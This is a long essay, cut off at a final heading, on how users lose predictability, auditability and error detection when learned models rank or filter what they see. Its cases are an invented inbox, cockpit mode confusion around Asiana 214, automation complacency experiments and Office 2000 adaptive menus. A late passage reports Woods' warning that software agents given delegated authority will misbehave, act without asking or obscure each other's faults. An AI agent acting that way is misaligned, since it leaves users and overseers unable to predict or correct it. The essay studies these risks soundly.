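# What users lose when a model's judgment replaces fixed interface rules

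## What changes when a model decides what you see

Mail programs, file browsers, news feeds and search engines all have to order items, and most also leave some out. For a long time they mainly used transparent rules, which are ordering or filtering procedures that the user can state and apply by hand, such as newest first, alphabetical by name, or every message containing the word "invoice". Many programs now rely on model judgment instead. A learned model, which is software that takes its behaviour from patterns in data rather than written instructions, estimates how much each item matters to the user, and the program shows, hides or orders items accordingly. This estimate, called the item's inferred relevance, may be based on the user's past behaviour, the item's content or its context.

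Letting a model decide what people see can save them a lot of reading. It also affects how well they can predict what the program will do, check afterwards why it did it, and notice when it has gone wrong.

### An inbox of six messages

Suppose a user receives six messages. The mail program can list them newest first. Or, roughly as current AI inboxes do, it can put the messages a model scores highly in a main list and move the rest to a tab labeled "Other".

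| Arrived | Message | Newest first | By inferred importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:40 | Shoe shop: weekend sale | 1 | Other |
| 11:05 | Manager: slides for Thursday | 2 | 2 |
| 10:20 | Head office: "action required", new staff photo | 3 | 1 |
| 09:30 | Letting agent: lease renewal, sign by Friday | 4 | Other |
| 08:50 | Colleague: lunch today? | 5 | 3 |
| 08:15 | Sister: photos from the weekend | 6 | 4 |

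With newest first, the user knows before opening the program that the latest message will be at the top. With the model, the user might guess that the manager's message will come first and be wrong, because a circular with "action required" in its subject line scored higher. Predictability means that the user can tell beforehand what the system will do. It depends on the user's mental model, their working idea of how the system behaves, which is hard to keep up to date if the scores shift with every message the user opens or ignores. In aviation, an action by an automated system that its operator did not expect is called an automation surprise.

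A system is auditable if people can later establish what it did and why, and reproduce the result. When messages are sorted by date, anyone can reproduce the order from the arrival times. When a model ranks them, reproducing the order requires the messages, the model and the user's history as it stood at the time. The provider may have kept all of this, but the user has only the screen, perhaps with a short reason next to a message, and can't test that reason.

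Sorting by a model also weakens error detection, the user's ability to notice that a result is wrong or missing. In a list sorted by date, the arrival times would show if a message was in the wrong place. But when the model puts the letting agent's message about the lease under "Other", nothing in the main list shows that the agent has written. To find out, the user has to read everything under "Other", which uses up the time the sorting saved, or wait until the agent phones on Friday.

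Date order can also hide important messages. *EmailValet* (Kokkalis, Köhn and colleagues, 2013), a study of human help with email, describes how new messages push important requests out of view, so that people miss them. By Wednesday the lease may be sixty messages down, but the user knows that older messages are further down and can find it by scrolling.

A system can support some of these abilities without the others. After some months, the user may know that the manager's mail always lands near the top but still be unable to find out why. With a complete log of scores, an engineer could reconstruct Monday's order exactly, even though nobody could have predicted it. A user can both predict and audit a rule they wrote themselves, such as one that moves mail from anyone they have never written to into "Other", but that rule hides the lease just as thoroughly as the model did. Its one advantage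 here is that a user who expects a letter from a stranger knows where to look. In what follows, legibility means how far a user can do all three.

### Deterministic, transparent and correct

Complaints about model-based sorting often run together three properties that have little to do with each other.

A deterministic system gives the same output for the same input and state. Date order is deterministic, and so is much of machine learning. A trained model with fixed parameters and no random element returns the same score every time it gets the same message and state. Its output can still differ between Monday and Tuesday because the state changes as the user opens some messages and ignores others. Replacing a rule with a model therefore need not make the system less deterministic, but the user loses the ability to work out the answer.

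Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives a strict test of that ability, which researchers call simulatability. A person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation behind the result. Lipton points out that an unwieldy list of rules can therefore be less transparent than a compact neural network. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) likewise counts a single perceptron, a neural network with one unit, as simulatable but excludes simple systems with too many rules. For the same reason, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of models that people can inspect directly, limits the depth of its decision trees, which reach a result through a series of questions.

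Someone who has built up a chain of mail filters over several years may not know where tomorrow's message will go, even though each filter is a plain sentence and the whole chain is deterministic. In many filter lists, the first rule that matches determines the outcome. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) shows that in such a list a rule's own condition is not a sufficient explanation, because the earlier rules must also have failed to match. Suppose filter 1 keeps everything from the manager in the main inbox and filter 2 moves everything containing "survey" to "Other". If a message about a survey ends up in "Other", the full reason is that it contained the word and that the manager did not send it. With forty filters, explaining what the last one did can mean checking the thirty-nine before it.

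Lipton adds that a whole decision tree can grow much faster than the path to any single result. The owner of the filters may therefore need only a few minutes to trace what happened to one message, but must keep the entire chain in mind to predict how any message will be treated.

A fixed rule can work as designed and still order mail badly, as when newest first put a shoe sale above a lease. Fixed rules also can't do much of what people want. *Opportunities for Automating Email Processing* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) found that half of the automations people needed for their mail were impossible in popular email clients.

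### Misses and false alarms

We assume four of the six messages matter to the user, all except the shoe sale and the circular. The model's main list contains three of these four, plus the circular. The circular is a false alarm, an unimportant item that the system presented as important. The lease is a miss, an important item that the system hid, ranked low or left out. Recall, the share of relevant items that a search or filter finds, is three out of four.

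The user can count the false alarms from the screen. Nobody can calculate the recall without opening "Other", because the lease, one of the four important messages, is in there. The user can also correct a false alarm by marking the circular as unimportant, and the model can learn from that. A miss doesn't lead to a click or a complaint. An inbox that hides one important message a week can therefore look the same from day to day as one that hides none, and user feedback will probably reveal more about false alarms than about misses.

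Research on perception describes a related difficulty. No sensory signal stands for absence, so a person who concludes that something is absent has to assume that they would have detected it if it had been there. *Stage 2 Registered Report: Metacognitive asymmetries in visual perception* (Mazor, Moran and Fleming, 2021) makes this argument and notes that people are slower and less confident when they report the absence of a visual stimulus than its presence, and that their confidence is a poorer guide to their accuracy. Simple visual tasks are quite different from reading email, but the inference has the same form. Someone who reads a date-ordered list to the end can soundly think, "The agent has not written, or I would have seen it." The same thought comes just as easily to someone reading the model's list, but the assumption that they would have seen the message is false.

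According to *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, people usually overlook missing information unless something signals the gap. In an experiment on product choice, the researchers gave some participants a cue by asking them to rate every attribute of a product, including those the description omitted. A counter reading "2 messages in Other" is a much weaker cue, because it gives the number of hidden messages but doesn't mention the lease.

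A second model could check the first one's work, but it may miss omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this on clinical notes like those AI tools draft from recorded consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing a single error, and measured how often a language model scored the flawed copy lower. Guessing would give 0.50. Across eight designs, the checkers reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing fact. Results improved when the checker first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the more sensitive of the two methods that did this flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, along with 6.2% of the clean ones.

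Human reviewers may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation by Biro's group with 20 physicians and 18 drafts, four of them flawed. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one addressed all four. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians who commented on AI summaries of patient records reported missing information more often than invented information.

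These physicians could compare the output with the patient's message or the record, but the inbox user has only the list. Most of the difference between misses and false alarms in the inbox therefore comes from what is on the screen, and closer attention by the user would not remove it.

### The gulf of evaluation

Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, called this kind of gap a gulf and distinguished two between a person and a machine. The gulf of execution lies between what the person wants and the actions the machine accepts. The gulf of evaluation lies between the machine's state and the person's goals. It is wide when the user cannot readily tell what the system did, or whether that was what they wanted. Norman credited the idea to his colleagues Jim Hollan and Ed Hutchins.

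Crossing the gulf of evaluation takes four steps: the system displays something, and the person perceives it, interprets it, and compares the interpretation with the original goal. In the inbox, the process fails at display for the lease, because the main list doesn't show it. The process fails at interpretation for the circular, because the user sees it at the top but cannot tell what its position means.

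Norman's own refrigerator shows how a user can get lost with only two controls. One dial was for the freezer and the other for fresh food, but the two interacted, and he suspected that one thermostat and one cooling mechanism served both compartments. After each change he had to wait 24 hours for the temperature to settle, which made it hard to connect the result with the action. An inbox that learns from clicks can have the same defect. A user might mark a circular as unimportant on Monday, see a different order on Thursday, and not know whether the first caused the second.

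Information can also be present in a form that does not help. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) describes an operator who wants to control how fast the water in a tank is rising but has a meter that shows only the current level. The operator has to watch the meter and calculate the rate mentally. Similarly, the lease is in the program, one click away, but the user wants to know whether anything important is missing, and the display doesn't show that.

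Norman warned that a "powerful, intelligent" system can turn its user into a passive observer, and that a system with too little power leaves the user so much translating to do that they also feel out of control.

### The comparison with a human assistant

One reason to let a model decide what users see is the volume of messages. Primary care physicians typically spend an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages, according to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*. At that rate, they can miss things even in a complete list sorted by date, because nobody reads every line carefully.

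People with too much mail have also long handed it to somebody else. Executive assistants direct their employers' attention to important messages and keep the unimportant ones away, and few employers ask for the reason behind each choice. If they did, the answer would not meet Lipton's test, since he observes that humans have none of the forms of transparency he defines. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue more generally in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics may hold automated decisions to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill opposes the argument that, because opaque AI decision makers are at least as transparent as human ones, the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken.

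The objection has practical support. Kokkalis and colleagues gave 28 people a mail program in which three remote assistants read incoming messages and turned them into a list of tasks. Over a week, participants completed twice as many of their email tasks with this help as without it. Human summaries are also an imperfect standard for comparison. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated patient records, clinicians rated the AI's summary above the clinician's in 25 of 70 cases, and in one of those the clinician had left out something significant.

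However, the assistants in the email study worked under tight limits. In a survey of 585 people before the study, 38.1% said they would share no mail with such an assistant, and 35.4% said they would share only a few hand-picked messages. The program therefore showed assistants the latest 100 messages by default, prevented them from deleting any, and logged every action. Its designers didn't expect users to read the log often, but expected it to act as a deterrent and give users peace of mind, as a security camera does. Assistants could also ask users what they wanted. After one user declined a task, an assistant opened a chat to ask whether to keep creating tasks from that sender.

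This weakens the second step of the argument Hill sets out. Employers can accept not knowing an assistant's reasons partly because they can restrict the assistant, check the log if something seems wrong, and expect a question in doubtful cases. The model in the invented inbox moved the lease to "Other" without a question to the user, although a designer could add one.

Cockpits, menus, social feeds, document searches, email, generated interfaces and software agents are useful cases because they differ in how much the user can predict, check and notice. They also include some cases where the model's judgment served people better than the fixed rule did.

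## Cockpit automation that pilots misread

Airliners carried software that acted for its operators long before email programs did. The autopilots and autothrottles described here follow fixed, deterministic rules written by engineers and contain no learned model. Pilots train on these systems before they carry passengers, yet they have still misread them, sometimes fatally. Cockpit automation is therefore a good test of how far fixed rules and training go towards making a system easy to understand.

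Much of the trouble comes from modes, which are settings that determine how a system responds to an input. Caps lock, for example, determines whether a key types "a" or "A". Mode confusion means acting on a system while believing it is in one mode when it is in another. With caps lock, the mistake appears on the screen after one letter. But an airliner has several automated systems with many modes each, and some modes change without a command from the pilot, for instance when the aircraft reaches a set altitude. A pilot who has lost track of the mode may then experience an automation surprise, in which the automation does something the pilot did not expect.

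### Asiana flight 214

On July 6, 2013, a Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul struck a seawall at San Francisco International Airport. Three of the 291 passengers died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, summarises its findings in *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*. Lacagnina (2014) retells the board's full report, with heights and speeds, in *Mismanaged Descent*.

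The pilot flying was a captain with 9,684 flight hours, but only 33.5 of them were in the 777. The instructor beside him had 3,208 hours in 777s and was on his first flight as an instructor. They were making a visual approach, and about five nautical miles from the runway they were 450 feet too high. Around this time the pilot also set the altitude selector to 3,000 feet, the height to climb to if they had to abandon the landing. The mode changes then followed in this order:

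1. To descend faster, the pilot selected flight level change, a mode that takes the aircraft to the selected altitude. The aircraft was already below 3,000 feet, so the autopilot raised the nose and the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, moved the thrust levers forward for a climb.
2. The pilot disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers back to idle and pushed the nose down.
3. Because he had moved the levers by hand, the autothrottle changed to a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where they are and does not control airspeed.
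4. Neither of the two pilots noticed the change, and nor did a third pilot who was observing. According to HindSight (2014), an aviation safety magazine, the word HOLD was showing in green on a display in front of each pilot.

At 500 feet the airspeed was exactly on target, at 137 knots, and the lights beside the runway showed the aircraft only slightly high. But the speed was falling rapidly, and the engines were turning at 24% when the approach needed about 56%. The crew needed to know how fast the speed was changing, much like the tank operator in the example from Norman's colleagues, whose meter showed the level when he needed the rate. A little later the instructor said, "It's low." The pilot still expected the autothrottle to control the speed, so he apparently thought the instructor meant the aircraft's height, and he raised the nose, which slowed the aircraft further. The instructor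 pushed the thrust levers forward at 114 knots, too late for the aircraft to climb away.

The pilot told investigators he believed the autothrottle was "always working". Lacagnina reports that other Asiana pilots and instructors had similar misunderstandings. The belief was close to the truth. According to an account published by Informa Markets, whose author took part in the board meeting that closed the case, an autothrottle the crew has disconnected completely will turn itself back on and add thrust if the speed gets low, but one that is still connected and in HOLD will not. Even the ground instructor who had taught the captain's class did not understand this.

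A second exception could have saved the flight. The autothrottle returns to controlling speed when the autopilot and both flight directors, which display steering guidance, are off. The crew switched off each flight director, but the two were never off at the same time. If they had been, the autothrottle would have held 137 knots, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides for the board's meeting, notes that the 777's operating and training manuals did not mention this exception.

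The NTSB gave a probable cause in four parts: the crew mismanaged the descent, the pilot flying unintentionally deactivated automatic speed control, the crew did not monitor the airspeed adequately, and they were late to abandon the landing once they knew they were low and slow. It also named five contributing factors:

- the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot flight director systems, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described inadequately, making mode errors more likely;
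- nonstandard communication between the pilots about their use of these systems;
- the pilot's inadequate training in visual approaches;
- the instructor's inadequate supervision;
- fatigue.

Mode confusion was one cause among several. The crew were already in a bad position before anyone selected flight level change mode, and the instruments showed the airspeed throughout. Still, the NTSB called for a less complex design, as well as training, to address the pilot's "faulty mental model."

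### What pilots knew about their automation

Two decades before the crash, *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) documented the same kind of gap. Sarter and Woods studied the Boeing 737-300's flight management system, which can fly a programmed route and control the aircraft's path through many modes.

The researchers first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, asking for specific occasions when the system had surprised them, and received 135 replies. Thirty-eight reports concerned how the system calculates and flies a descent, which pilots said they could not visualise. Another 28 described mode changes nobody had commanded. Most often, the system had dropped the pilot's chosen rate of climb or descent because the airspeed had moved out of range. They then watched ten crews in 15 training sessions and saw similar difficulties. The crews quickly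 learned "recipes" for standard tasks, but many could not explain why the recipes worked.

In the third study, 20 pilots each flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience flying the aircraft, and six were finishing their training on it. Sarter and Woods designed the flight around situations likely to expose gaps in the pilots' knowledge. Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route, while more than 14 had trouble with each of seven less common ones.

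In one of these, the pilots had to describe how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the levers forward again if the pilot only pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect the autothrottle. Sixteen of the 20 left that step out. Of the four who included it, one thought it was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen without it.

Later in the flight, the researchers cut off the signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The corresponding symbols disappeared from a display the pilots were looking at, and some took several minutes to notice. Sarter and Woods concluded that "cueing by absence" may be a poor way to indicate a fault. The owner of the invented inbox got the same kind of cue when the lease was missing from the main list.

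Some pilots did not know they had gaps in their knowledge. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can get by for years with a few familiar modes, and the situations that would expose a mistaken belief are rare. Pilots could report only the surprises they had noticed, which limits what the questionnaire can show. The simulator study is limited because several of its findings rest on answers to questions about hypothetical events, and a pilot who forgets a step in conversation might remember it when the levers start to move.

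Sarter and Woods organised their findings around three questions that the researcher Earl Wiener had identified as the most common in such cockpits: "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" A pilot who cannot answer the first can hardly tell whether the system is doing something wrong. Pilots need an auditable system to answer the second and a predictable one to answer the third.

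Barshi, Degani and colleagues report in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that pilots were still asking such questions after the two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. If the autopilot wrongly trimmed the aircraft nose-down, pulling back on the control column stopped the trim motor. But if the command came from MCAS, an automatic system added to the MAX, the same pull did not stop it. The crew of the first flight to crash did not know that MCAS existed. The designers could predict exactly what the pull would do, but the result would have looked random to the pilots because it depended on something they could not see.

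### Searching for surprises in advance

In principle, engineers can look for such mismatches before anyone flies the aircraft. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes a method. The engineer writes two state machines, which are lists of states with rules about which event leads from one state to another. One represents the real system, and the other represents the pilot's mental model of it. A model checker, a program that explores every state the two machines can reach, then looks for a sequence of events after which they disagree.

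This example uses a toy autothrottle, loosely based on the Asiana case, that leaves out almost everything about a real 777. Its three states are SPEED, CLIMB and HOLD. The pilot knows only about SPEED and CLIMB, and believes that moving the levers by hand changes nothing.

| Event | Autothrottle in SPEED | Autothrottle in CLIMB | Autothrottle in HOLD | Pilot's mental model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
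| Select level change | goes to CLIMB | stays in CLIMB | goes to CLIMB | CLIMB |
| Pull levers to idle | stays in SPEED | goes to HOLD | stays in HOLD | no change |
| Press speed button | stays in SPEED | goes to SPEED | goes to SPEED | SPEED |

The two machines agree if they are in states with the same name. The checker starts both in SPEED and tries all three events. Pulling the levers or pressing the speed button changes nothing, and selecting level change takes both machines to CLIMB. The checker then tries the three events from CLIMB. When it pulls the levers to idle, the autothrottle goes to HOLD but the pilot's model stays in CLIMB, so the checker stops and prints the sequence of events that led there, which is selecting level change and then pulling the levers to idle.

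Suppose an engineer repairs this by sending the autothrottle to SPEED instead of HOLD. The checker finds a new disagreement after the same two events, because the pilot still believes the autothrottle is in CLIMB. This disagreement is less dangerous because the autothrottle is controlling the speed. Teaching the pilot the missing HOLD rule instead would make the machines identical, but only if the pilot remembers the rule while busy with a landing.

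Rushby applied the method to a surprise that a NASA study had observed in a simulator. A captain climbing to 5,000 feet had set the autopilot to stop climbing at that altitude. As the aircraft came near, the autopilot began to level off, which cancelled the instruction to stop. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which ended the levelling-off. With no limit left, the aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet and levelled off at about 5,500. The only warning was that the letters "ALT" had disappeared from a small window on the display.

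Rushby built the mental model by assuming that a pilot believes the limit stays in force until the aircraft reaches the altitude. The checker found the sequence in 0.24 seconds. He then tried a repair that two other researchers had proposed after analysing the case by hand. The checker found a new surprise in the repaired version, and another after his next change. The version that passed had seven states.

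He also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that randomly flips the pilot's belief. If the pilot checked a light before each action to see whether the limit was set, that was enough to prevent surprises after the pilot's own actions.

Rushby stressed that he did not know how accurately his description matched the real autopilot. His method also covers only a small part of human thinking. It cannot detect that a pilot is too busy to look at the light, and a check against one plausible mental model does not rule out surprises for pilots who hold another. The method still has uses outside aviation. In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) looked for ambiguities that could confuse drivers. They found 23 nondeterministic transitions and traced them to three ambiguities in the system's specification.

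The method needs an explicit, finite description of the system. The full description of many real systems is infinite or too large to search, so Rushby left out detail. For example, he recorded only whether the aircraft was near its target altitude, not the altitude itself. He could do this because engineers had already divided the autopilot's behaviour into named modes with written rules for moving between them.

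A large learned model comes with no such description. Its behaviour depends on a vast number of parameters acting together, and its input may be any message. A computer running the model has far too many states to search, and the model has no named modes that would let an engineer reduce them. In the invented inbox, no rule sends lease renewals to "Other". The user's half of the comparison is also hard to write down, because "important mail comes first" does not settle where a particular message should go. Engineers can still check the ordinary software around the model, for instance to see whether a mail program can ever delete a message without asking.

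### Why people stop checking

Knowing how a system works does not help an operator who has stopped looking at it. Researchers use the term "automation complacency" when people check an automated system less because it has usually been right.

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested 24 adults on a simple flight simulation. Participants steered a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored four gauges for faults. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. If the routine missed one, the participant was supposed to notice it and press a key.

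For half the participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for some of them and nine for the rest. For the other half of the participants, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Participants with the alternating routine soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while detection in the constant group remained low. The researchers turned the routine off for the last 20 minutes, and the constant group improved but still caught fewer faults than the alternating group.

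The consistency of the routine's performance mattered, but within the constant group it made no significant difference whether the routine caught 14 faults or nine. The researchers' explanation was that people form an opinion of a steady system early and then stop revising it.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 people in total. After about 20 minutes, participants were substantially worse at detecting automation failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied. But when watching the gauges was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

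This gives some reason to doubt that "complacency" is the right word. In the 1992 experiment, the researchers told participants to focus on steering and fuel, and to supervise the routine as well. Someone who rarely looks at the gauges under those instructions may be dividing their attention sensibly. Also, not every experiment finds the effect. In an earlier simulation of air traffic control, people with a computer aid that occasionally failed did no worse at detecting conflicts than people without one.

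Real automation is also much more reliable than a routine that misses one fault in eight. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could limit performance after a total failure even when automation is between 99% and 100% reliable, but they did not test this. If they are right, users who are busy with other work, as most people are when they read email, will do little to check an inbox that sorts nearly everything correctly.

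### Reconstruction, and the comparison with AI agents

Fixed rules did not make the aircraft predictable to the Asiana crew, who noticed the falling speed too late. But the rules did allow investigators with access to the aircraft's records and design to work out afterwards which mode each system was in, which action had changed it and which rule gave that action its effect. Investigators could also say what would have happened if the crew had acted differently, as with the two flight director switches. Lacagnina reports that Boeing's test pilots repeated the approach in a simulator, starting from the point where the aircraft was 450 feet too high, and found it impossible to stabilise by 500 feet without exceeding the airline's limits on descent rate.

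David Woods, one of the two researchers behind the 1993 studies, has since applied this work to AI. In his slides *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (2025), he warns that software agents will misbehave as people delegate more authority to them, and that greater capability will make the consequences larger. He draws on the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines. Such a machine cannot detect whether its model of the world matches the world it is in, so it may take an action that would be right in some other situation.

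Woods supports the comparison with a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents by Rayo and colleagues. They found that crews could be unsure which system had authority over what, that changes in the automation's configuration could be hidden or poorly communicated, and that one automated system could obscure another's misbehaviour. Woods proposes, among other things, a "What's Next" diagram that would show people what a group of agents is about to do. He is less hopeful about explanations, citing a study in which an AI system's explanations did not improve how well people and the system performed together. His slides give little detail of that study, and the accident evidence comes from aviation, so they make a case for testing agents in this way more than they show how today's agents fail.

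The comparison fits agents better than it fits a sorted inbox. An agent may have a setting that lets it act without asking, and a user who forgets that the setting is on is experiencing mode confusion in the strict sense. This matters most with agents that can change mail and files. A model that ranks messages has no modes to confuse, but it surprises users when its scores shift. That is closer to the problem the 737 MAX pilots faced, where the result depended on something they could not see.

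People reading email have advantages over pilots. They are rarely seconds from disaster, most sorting mistakes do them no harm, and they can usually stop and look through everything. But they have no training in how the model works and no colleague watching the same screen, and because the stakes are low, they have little reason to check. They may also never discover that a message was hidden, whereas a pilot who loses track of the airspeed will find out within minutes.

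The NTSB spent nearly a year investigating flight 214, but nobody will investigate a misplaced lease renewal that way, even if the provider has kept the necessary records.

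## Menus that rearranged themselves

In Word 97, the File menu held the same commands in the same places every time a user opened it. Microsoft changed this in Office 2000, whose menus adapted to each user. McGrenere, Baecker and Booth (2002) describe these menus in *An Evaluation of a Multiple Interface Design Solution for Bloated Software*. Each menu first opened as a short version with only some of its commands. To see the full menu, the user held the mouse over the short one for a few seconds or clicked an arrow at the bottom. A command chosen from the full menu appeared in the short one the next time the user opened it. If the user then didn't use that command for long enough, it dropped out of the short menu but stayed in the full one.

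Word processors gained features with every release, and most people used only a small fraction of them. Microsoft could not have suited everybody with one short menu, because two people doing similar work often used different features.

The menus were much simpler than the learned models that sort email today. According to Findlater and McGrenere's *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, Microsoft's algorithm relied mainly on how often and how recently the user had chosen each command. A user might have been able to work out the result by hand from the record of their choices, but Word did not let them view or edit that record. They could only erase it or turn the adaptive menus off.

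A user therefore had trouble predicting whether Page Setup would be in the short menu, and could not find out later why it had gone. Its absence was easier to notice than the lease's, because someone who opens the File menu to find Page Setup knows what they are looking for.

### Shneiderman and Maes

Two years before Office 2000 appeared, the computer scientists Shneiderman and Maes debated at two conferences whether software should adapt itself to its users at all. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997) contains excerpts from those debates.

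Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for programs in which people point at things on the screen, see the effect at once and can easily reverse it. He wanted interfaces to be "comprehensible, predictable, and controllable", mainly because people who feel in control of a program can take responsibility for the decisions they make with it.

Shneiderman also thought that people would see things in a good display that no programmer had planned for. One of his demonstrations plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days before someone decided on their treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, but many cases took far longer. The plot also contained odd lines of dots, which his team took for a bug. When they clicked on the dots, they found people from one county who were all brought in on the same day and faced the same drug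 charge. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate such patterns.

Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, argued that overloaded computer users eventually have to delegate. Twenty years earlier, she said, every file on a computer was where its user had put it, and nothing changed unless the user changed it. By 1997, the screen showed a network that changed constantly and that nobody had organised, and the people using it had less training than before and more to keep track of.

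Maes's answer was the software agent, a program that learns a user's interests and acts on them without waiting for a command. Letizia, an agent built in her laboratory, read ahead from the web page a user was viewing and pointed out links that matched their interests. Another laboratory project, Kasbah, let people create agents to haggle over second-hand books and CDs. Maes compared using an agent to leaving a car with a mechanic. The owner gives up control over the details and doesn't mind, as long as the mechanic does a reasonable job.

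The two agreed more than the title of the debate suggests. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation rather than replace it, and that users must understand what an agent does, know its limits, and be able to bypass it. She had chosen tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as suggesting a web page, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that were always right.

Shneiderman conceded "half a point". When someone saves a file, the computer makes complicated and changing decisions about where on the disk to put it, but the user can always get the file back. He did not object to adaptive algorithms at that level, as long as users could still predict what the program would do.

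The Office 2000 menus don't meet this condition, because people had to use the part that adapted. They also don't meet one of Maes's own principles, "Make the user model available to the user." Shneiderman quoted this principle with approval and complained that most work on agents ignored it.

When an audience member asked about cockpits, Shneiderman replied that operators tend to switch automation off when they are unsure what their actions will do. That can happen, but the pilot flying Asiana 214 trusted the autothrottle too much.

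Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. A man used that camera to photograph the debate, unaware that it focused only on whatever was in the centre of the frame. It focused on a poster behind the speakers, and almost all the pictures were unusable, which Shneiderman discovered only when he went through the slides.

Shneiderman ended by urging researchers to stop arguing about whose system was friendlier and to measure people doing realistic tasks. Several groups ran such studies over the following decade, mostly with menus and toolbars.

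### The cost of moving things

Earlier experiments had mixed results. *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues, 2006) reviews several of them. In 1985, Greenberg and Witten found that people worked faster with a menu that shortened the path to the entries they used most. In 1989, Mitchell and Shneiderman reordered menus by frequency of use, and people became slower and felt disoriented. The 1985 menu had more than a thousand entries, so its users had probably never learned where things were, and rearranging them disrupted little.

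In 2004, Findlater and McGrenere compared three split menus, each with four commands set apart at the top and the rest listed below. In the static version, the top four never changed. In the adaptable version, users chose them by clicking arrows, and in the adaptive version, the software selected them automatically.

The researchers tried to make the adaptive menu as predictable as they could. Two of its top places went to frequently used commands and two to recently used ones. Suppose the frequent pair is Save, with 40 uses, and Print, with 25, and the recent pair is Open, with 6, and Close, with 9. Suppose also that Close was used more recently than Open. When the user picks Page Setup from the lower part of the menu, the software compares the use counts of Open, the less recently used of the recent pair, and Print, the less used of the frequent pair. Open has fewer uses, so it drops to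 the lower part and Page Setup takes a place at the top. If Open had been used more than Print, Print would have dropped instead.

This rule is deterministic and fits in a few lines of code. But to predict that choosing Page Setup will move Open, the user has to remember how often they have used Open and Print, and whether they used Open or Close more recently. Six of the 27 participants complained that the adaptive menu was inconsistent.

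The task came from the log of an office assistant who used Word for several hours a day. Each participant worked through 200 of her menu selections, about four weeks' worth. The commands were renamed as cities, drinks and the like so that knowing Word would not help. Participants did the same sequence twice with each menu and could set up the adaptable one during the break between the two runs. The second run took 307 seconds on average with the static menu, 319 with the adaptable one and 332 with the adaptive one.

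The adaptive menu was slower than the static one regardless of the order in which people tried them. The adaptable menu was faster than the adaptive one only among people who had already used another design. Five participants did not customise their menus properly, and four of them had been given the adaptable menu first, before they had seen how much a well-chosen top four items could help. The other 22 averaged 301 seconds with the adaptable menu, almost exactly the same as with the static one.

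The researchers knew in advance which commands each sequence used most, which gave the static menu an advantage it would lack in a real product. But the adaptive menu started with the same four commands at the top, so its changes seem to have slowed people down overall.

Setting up the adaptable menu took 142 seconds on average, which the timings do not include. The 22 people who customised it were about 26 seconds faster with it than with the adaptive menu. At the office assistant's pace, they would need roughly five months to save as much time as setup took. Even so, 15 of the 27 participants liked the adaptable menu best, eight preferred the adaptive one and four the static one. Fifteen found the adaptive menu the most frustrating, 10 the static one and one the adaptable one.

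These results do not show whether the adaptive menu was slower because commands moved or because people had to deal with a menu in two parts. Fischer and Schwan (2008), in *Adaptively shortened pull down menus*, tested Office-style menus with 31 people to separate the effect of moving commands from the effect of showing fewer of them. They compared a standard menu with a shortened one, in which the remaining commands closed up, and a gapped one, which left spaces where commands were hidden. People were slower and made more errors with the shortened menu than with the standard one. They were faster with the gapped menu than with the shortened one, even though the mouse had further to travel, which suggests that they were aiming for where a command used to be. The gapped menu was still slower than the standard one, so the movement of commands may not fully explain the delay.

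### Users who did not know the menus were adapting

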